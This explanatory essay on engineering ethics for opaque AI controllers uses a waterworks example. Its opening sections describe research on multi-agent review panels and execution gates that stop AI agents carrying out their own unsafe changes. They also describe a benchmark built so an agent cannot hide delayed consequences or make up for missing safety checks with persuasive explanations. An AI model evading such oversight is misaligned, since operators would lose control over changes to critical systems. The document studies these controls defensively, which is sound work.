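### Checking changes that AI agents propose

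AI agents can propose changes faster than people can review them. The mixed panel of AI reviewers that He and Yu tested approved only 0.3% of unsafe changes to cloud systems. Their design also prevents the agent that proposes a change from making it. The agent instead submits a contract that lists the resources it wants to alter, the exact operations, and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as having at least one usable backup. It attaches a signed record of what it observed and which tools it used.

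Software then scores how much damage the change could do, based on how far it reaches, whether it is reversible and how complete the evidence is. Low-risk changes go to two reviewers, and riskier ones go to four or seven. Each reviewer works in an isolated environment that it can read but not alter, and signs its vote. A separate gate checks the votes and is the only part of the system that can carry out the change.

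Each vote applies only to the state of the system at the time of the review. Likewise, in a plant, if an agent gets approval to take one pump out of service and another pump then breaks, the approval should lapse. The lapsed approval would be a small example of the invalidated decisions that concern Belter and Głąbowski.

The median review time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. Researchers He and Yu assumed that a person would take 12 minutes, but did not measure this. They removed features one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

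| Version of the panel | Unsafe changes approved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.3% |
| Every vote given equal weight | 2.1% |
| No reviewer can veto | 3.7% |
| No requirement for diversity | 6.9% |

The 0.3% comes from 600 trials, but these covered only 120 different unsafe changes, each tested five times. By the 3/n rule, even if none of the 120 had got through, the true rate for similar new changes could be as high as 2.5%. An owner whose agents propose thousands of changes a month would need a much larger test.

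ADMITBench is closer to the needs of an industrial plant. Misra and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge an AI's proposed action separately from its diagnosis. If a test scored only the diagnosis, an agent at the waterworks could get full marks for correctly working out that frost has frozen a level sensor, even if it then proposed restarting the pumps based on that sensor's latest reading.

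In ADMITBench, each proposal has to pass five checks:

- The record of the proposal is complete and valid.
- The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
- The AI understands the hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else.
- The AI has the authority to propose the action, and the action follows the plant's procedures.
- A simulation or a set of rules predicts no unacceptable physical consequences.

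A proposal that fails any of these gets no score, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for a missing safety check. The evaluator also sets how far ahead to predict, so an AI can't hide a delayed consequence by choosing a short period. Asking a person, waiting or checking a sensor can each be a correct answer. Proposals that pass are ranked by usefulness, and a separate audit checks whether a reviewer could reconstruct each verdict.

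The checks use fixed rules instead of a language model as judge, so the same proposal always gets the same verdict. Misra and colleagues have written rules for two plants, a cooled chemical reactor and a distillation column. They haven't published results for any AI model, so nobody yet knows how often models combine a correct diagnosis with an unacceptable action. The quality of the verdicts also depends on the quality of the rules. Fixed rules alone did badly in He and Yu's experiment because they could not take context into account.

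At the waterworks, fixed rules could check a proposed pumping schedule against the three safety constraints, since engineers can express those in numbers. A panel of AI reviewers could then look for problems that the rules don't cover, such as a schedule that clashes with planned work on the inlet pipe. An agent should have no way to change the guard. It could draft a new version of the guard's program, but an engineer would still have to read it, test it and carry it to the pump house.

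## Who answers for a system no one fully understands

The engineer who installs a new guard program in the pump house can sign a form saying it works, because somebody has read and tested it. Nobody at the waterworks could honestly sign the same form for the learned controller. That is an ethical problem even if the controller never harms anyone. Opacity is different from danger, since engineers understand motorcycles very well and motorcycles are still dangerous. When a system is opaque, it is hard for engineers to know what they are vouching for, and hard for people who get hurt to find out who must answer for it. The public also cannot judge a risk that they may be unable to avoid.

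### Vouching for what one cannot explain

The Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of Ethical Principles for the engineering profession* (2026) tells British engineers to work only within their current competence or under competent supervision, and to acknowledge uncertainty, unknowns and the limits of the evidence. A new principle on fast-moving technologies such as AI calls for proportionate precaution where harm could be serious or irreversible. The Engineering Council (2026) has also announced a new phase of work on engineering ethics, led by John McDermid, who co-wrote *Safer Complex Systems*.

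If competence means being able to explain how a component works, no engineer is competent to approve a learned controller, and all of them should refuse. This strict definition is partly justified, because people rely on an engineer's signature when they trust the engineer. In a 2021 survey cited in the Royal Academy of Engineering and Engineering Council's *Engineering Ethics* (2022), 84% of the British public trusted engineers to tell the truth. An engineer who can only repeat the supplier's test results is using that trust to vouch for something they know little about.

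But the strict reading would forbid too much. Engineers approved steel beams long before anyone could explain steel's strength in terms of its atoms. They could rely on tests because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. They can't rely on tests of a learned controller in the same way, because it may work well at two water levels and badly at one in between. The engineer can still vouch for a narrower claim, for example that the guard will stop the inflow in time at least 999 of every 1,000 times it is needed.

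A narrow claim can be true and still mislead, because residents who hear that engineers have approved the new system will probably assume that the engineers understand the controller. The Statement also tells engineers not to knowingly mislead others, so the approval should list the unknowns on the same page. At the waterworks, it would state that nobody can explain how the controller sets the flow, and that its training records contain no levels above 4.50 m.

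Some engineers may not notice that they have a problem. In an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering, the systems engineer David Short described the growing use of self-learning design tools for aerospace work that is not safety-critical. He doubted that everyone using the tools understood how they reach their decisions. The Statement can't do much about this by itself, because the profession can enforce its principles only against registered engineers and technicians, who in 2022 numbered 229,000 in a workforce of nearly 5 million.

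### Matthias's responsibility gap

If the reservoir overflows despite the guard, the people it floods will want to know who is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that with learning machines the answer may be nobody, because people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do. The operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else.

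Matthias's example of a machine without such a manual is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

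The waterworks' owners have frozen their controller so that it can't change after the engineers have tested it. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the supplier still can't describe in the manual what happens at 4.60 m.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that losing control does not remove responsibility. Suppose a man who knows he has epilepsy goes for a drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knowingly took the risk of driving, so most people would hold him responsible. On this view, owners who switch on a learned controller are in the same position.

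The chapter concedes that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. This matters little for the reservoir, because its owners have known from the beginning that it could overflow, even if they can't foresee every way the controller might go wrong. It matters more in a case like the Iberian blackout, where an owner could have found nothing wrong with the plant's protection and still have helped bring down the grid.

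### When everyone had a part in it

Philosophers distinguish Matthias's gap from the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible but it is hard to tell who is responsible for what. The handbook chapter illustrates this problem with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A sleeping crew member had left the doors open, nobody checked them, and the ship's design contributed.

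Large organisations had trouble assigning responsibility long before they had AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI makes this harder by bringing in more companies and adding a part that none of them can explain. They also think that people have used the term "responsibility gap" for several different gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might appear at the waterworks |
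|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who fairly deserves the blame | The reservoir overflows although everyone did a competent job |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to each other | An operator can't tell a colleague why the pumps are running |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | The town council refers every question to the supplier |
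| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Engineers consider only the savings on electricity |

One remedy is rarely enough because the problem has several parts. For example, a law that made the supplier pay for every flood would compensate the victims, but they still might not learn what caused the flooding.

The handbook chapter adds that a gap in blame may not matter much. A programmer can correct a fault without anyone being punished, and a community can honour the dead without finding a culprit. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further, arguing that such gaps are sometimes welcome. Accident investigation partly supports this. Britain's RAIB does not apportion blame, partly because witnesses speak more freely when they are not defending themselves. But this works only because its investigators can find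 out what happened and publish it, so having no one to blame is easier to accept than being unable to explain the accident.

### The operator as a crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can similarly absorb blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. Soon after the Uber crash in Tempe, the local police chief told a reporter that the company would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the operator. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

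Elish's most detailed example from aviation is Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the software that normally prevents a stall stopped doing so. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. As the nose rose further, the readings went outside the range the computer treated as valid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

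Elish found that American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. They gave less attention to the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for a flight, even though software now does most of the flying.

On 21 May 2026 a French appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Each received the maximum fine of €225,000, and both said they would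 appeal.

The verdict supports Elish's claim that the early reports looked too narrowly at the cockpit. It also shows that blame can shift, although here it took 17 years. Elish doesn't claim that operators always get the blame. In the Therac-25 accidents, the press blamed the computer, because the operators couldn't have known about the overdoses and investigators had months to find the fault before the story became public. She also doesn't deny that operators make mistakes. The French investigators still attribute the stall to the crew's actions, which is compatible with the companies having trained and equipped that crew badly.

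One test of whether it is fair to blame an operator is the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* applies this to captains who monitor several ships at once from an office on shore. If a captain can't follow what all the ships are doing, the owners must change the arrangement before they can expect the captain to keep the ships safe.

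The waterworks' owners would fail this test if they ignored their own figures. With the new housing estate, an operator has about 35 minutes to respond to a false high reading at the start of the morning peak, and responding takes 25 to 40 minutes. If it takes 38 minutes one morning and the town runs out of water, the operator will have failed at a task the owners knew might be impossible.

### Deciding who answers before anything happens

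In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener reverses Matthias's argument and claims that AI leaves us with too many responsible people. He is concerned with answerability, the duty to explain one's part in a harm to the people who suffered it. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him.

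Kiener then imagines a driverless car whose software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Its owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds both the engineer and the owner answerable, and sharing the responsibility doesn't reduce it for either of them. On this view, the pilots of flight 447 would also have had to answer for their part had they lived, so the French court's word "solely" fits badly with it.

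One weakness is that an answer may not be worth much. Kiener accepts that "I did my best, but I failed" can be enough when the person was not at fault, but a flooded family that heard this from 20 people would learn very little. Kiener himself thinks the difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people in practice.

Designers can reduce this difficulty because the duty to guard against a harm exists before the harm occurs. They can assign each duty to a named person and make sure that person has what they need to carry it out.

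| If this goes wrong | Who answers | What that person needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Water enters through a pipe that is missing from the drawings | The engineer who signed the hazard analysis | Time and staff to search the site |
| The guard stops the inflow too late | The engineer in charge of the guard | A testing budget, and authority to take the valve out of service |
| A retrained controller gives unsafe commands every day | The supplier's named engineer, and the waterworks engineer who accepted the update | Full test results, and the right to refuse the update |
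| An operator can't restart the pumps in time | The manager who sets staffing and training | Authority to put a second person on the shift |

Most of the people in the table are engineers and managers, and Menon and Alexander (2018) give a reason for this in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*. We forgive a driver who makes the wrong choice in a split second, but an engineer decides how a machine will react months earlier, so the public may reasonably expect a better decision. An operator who ignores an alarm is still responsible for that, but the others in the table can't put all the blame on the operator.

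### Risks that people cannot refuse

Someone who distrusts driverless taxis can take a bus, but a household can't easily do without mains water. A home that changes electricity supplier, where that is possible, stays on the same grid.

Suppose the learned controller saves £80,000 a year compared with a simple timer, and the owners pass this on to 40,000 households as £2 each. Twenty homes stand just below the reservoir, and an overflow would do £50,000 of damage to each. If an overflow happens once in 500 years on average, the expected damage is £1 million ÷ 500, or £2,000 a year. The savings are 40 times as large, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would strongly favour the controller. But each of the 20 households accepts £100 a year of expected damage in return for £2 a year, and has about a 6% chance of being flooded over 30 years.

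The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up costs and benefits in this way. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. If nothing could override that right, nobody would be allowed to drive a car. Hansson therefore accepts a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers put one another at risk, but all of them gain from being able to drive.

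It is not obvious how much the "system" includes. The 20 households would have the same water with a timer, so the fair comparison is between the timer and the learned controller, and on that comparison they lose. This holds even though the waterworks' owners might argue that having a water supply at all is worth far more than £100 a year to the households. The owners could fix this by spending part of the £80,000 on a flood wall, or by paying those households more than £98 a year each. Payment is a reasonable remedy for ruined carpets but not for a drowned child, so the wall should come first.

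Menon and Alexander similarly conclude that a safety improvement that moves risk from some people to others needs an explicit justification, even when the total risk falls. A compulsory vaccine, for example, may save many lives but harm a few people. They also contrast reducing every risk by a similar amount with reducing the largest risks first until all are about equal. The second policy would protect the 20 homes first, and seems fairer when the people most at risk had no say.

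A lack of consent is harder to remedy than an unfair share of the risk. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel regards the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, because some of its effects appear only in use. His *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) adapts the ethics of medical research into 16 conditions. For example, the experimenters should contain the risks, scale up gradually, inform the people affected and be able to stop the experiment. The people affected should be able to withdraw.

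A town's residents can't withdraw from its water supply. If the owners needed everyone's agreement, one resident could block an improvement that the rest badly wanted. Van de Poel's other conditions include approval by democratically legitimate bodies and a say for those affected in running and stopping the experiment, which could substitute for individual consent. At the waterworks, the town council could vote on the controller after a public explanation of its unknowns, and a petition from enough residents could force a new vote. This protection is weaker than a patient's right to leave a trial, so the owners should make up for some of the difference by exposing residents to less risk than they would ask volunteers to accept.

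### Whether a good record is enough

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane did so in 1971. Millions of people took it in the meantime, and few would say their doctors had wronged them. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used aspirin and similar cases to argue that medicine should care more about whether an AI system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it.

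Short argues that we trust most other drivers because they have been through training, even though we can't see inside their heads or predict exactly what they will do. He cites the driverless taxi company Waymo, which reports 92% less injury and 88% fewer vehicle damage claims than with an average competent human driver. If those figures hold up, a city that banned such taxis until someone could explain their networks would be accepting many avoidable injuries.

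Medicine also shows how a good record can mislead. Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 as a sedative that seemed remarkably safe for adults, but that record did not show whether it was safe for fetuses. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy, and researchers identified the protein it acts on only in 2010. An understanding of how a drug works can also mislead, so it is no substitute for testing. Researchers used what they had learned about aspirin to design rofecoxib, a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach, but Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

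The comparison with drugs is weakest for infrastructure. Researchers can give a drug to thousands of patients and compare them with thousands of others, and a doctor can stop the treatment for one patient who reacts badly. A country has only one electricity grid, so there is no second one to compare it with. Short's comparison with human drivers is also limited, because drivers usually make mistakes separately, whereas a thousand copies of one controller may make the same mistake at the same time.

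Engineers also have to repair infrastructure while people depend on it. If a learned controller fails and its supplier retrains it, the controller may then pass its tests, but without an explanation nobody can tell whether the failure will return under slightly different conditions. Other owners can't learn much from the failure either. At Davis-Besse, an engineer could warn that the same mistake would be worse at higher power because he understood how the reactor worked.

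No one has to explain every number inside a network to make these arguments. Residents need to know why the reservoir should not overflow and what will happen if it does, and engineers need to know what to repair. At the waterworks, people can explain most of this from the guard and the physics of the reservoir, whatever goes on inside the controller. Where no guard can work without AI, as with some hazards on city streets, that explanation is missing where people most need it, and they have to rely much more on a long and relevant track record.

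### Going ahead, stopping, or building something simpler

Before they commit, the waterworks' owners should write a short record of the decision. It should name the alternatives they rejected, including the timer, and list what nobody understands about the controller. It should also give any objections in the objectors' own words and state what would make the owners change their minds. The UK-RAS Network warns that design reviews rarely leave enough time for ethical reflection, so the owners would do better to hold a separate meeting for it.

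People with the right to object to a decision may still lack the power to stop it. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. Their managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. A seal in one of the boosters failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

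The engineer who signs for the guard should therefore be able to halt the waterworks project without a manager's agreement, and so should an independent reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. Too many vetoes could kill a useful project, but each week on the timer would cost the owners only about £1,500 in lost savings. After either person pauses the project, the owners could require both to agree in writing before it resumes.

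Refusing an opaque system can also do harm. Menon and Alexander mention remote regions without enough medical staff, where the alternative to an imperfect diagnostic machine may be no diagnosis. Suppose the waterworks' existing dosing equipment lets badly treated water reach the town once every 20 years, and a supplier's tests suggest that a learned dosing controller would do so only once every 60. If the owners waited ten years for somebody to explain the new controller before installing it, they could expect an extra third of an incident (10/20 − 10/60). If each incident made 300 people ill, the delay would make 100 more people ill on average.

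The crux is how far the owners can trust the figure of once in 60 years. If there is a 20% chance that the tests missed something and the true rate is once in 4 years, the average becomes

0.8/60 + 0.2/4 ≈ 0.063 incidents a year

or one in about 16 years, which is worse than the equipment they already have. The two options break even when the chance of such a mistake is one in seven. Opacity matters here because it makes that chance hard to reduce. A chemical sensor that kept badly dosed water out of the town's pipes would help more than an explanation of the network, since it would limit the harm if the tests were wrong.

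The case for building nothing is strongest when a failure would be irreversible, no simpler part could prevent it, and the people exposed would gain little. Leveson's objection to AI in nuclear command rests on similar grounds. Most decisions are less clear-cut, and a simpler system will often provide much of the benefit. The waterworks' £80,000 a year has to cover inspecting the guard, training the operators, retesting each new version of the controller and protecting the 20 homes. If it doesn't, the owners should install the timer.
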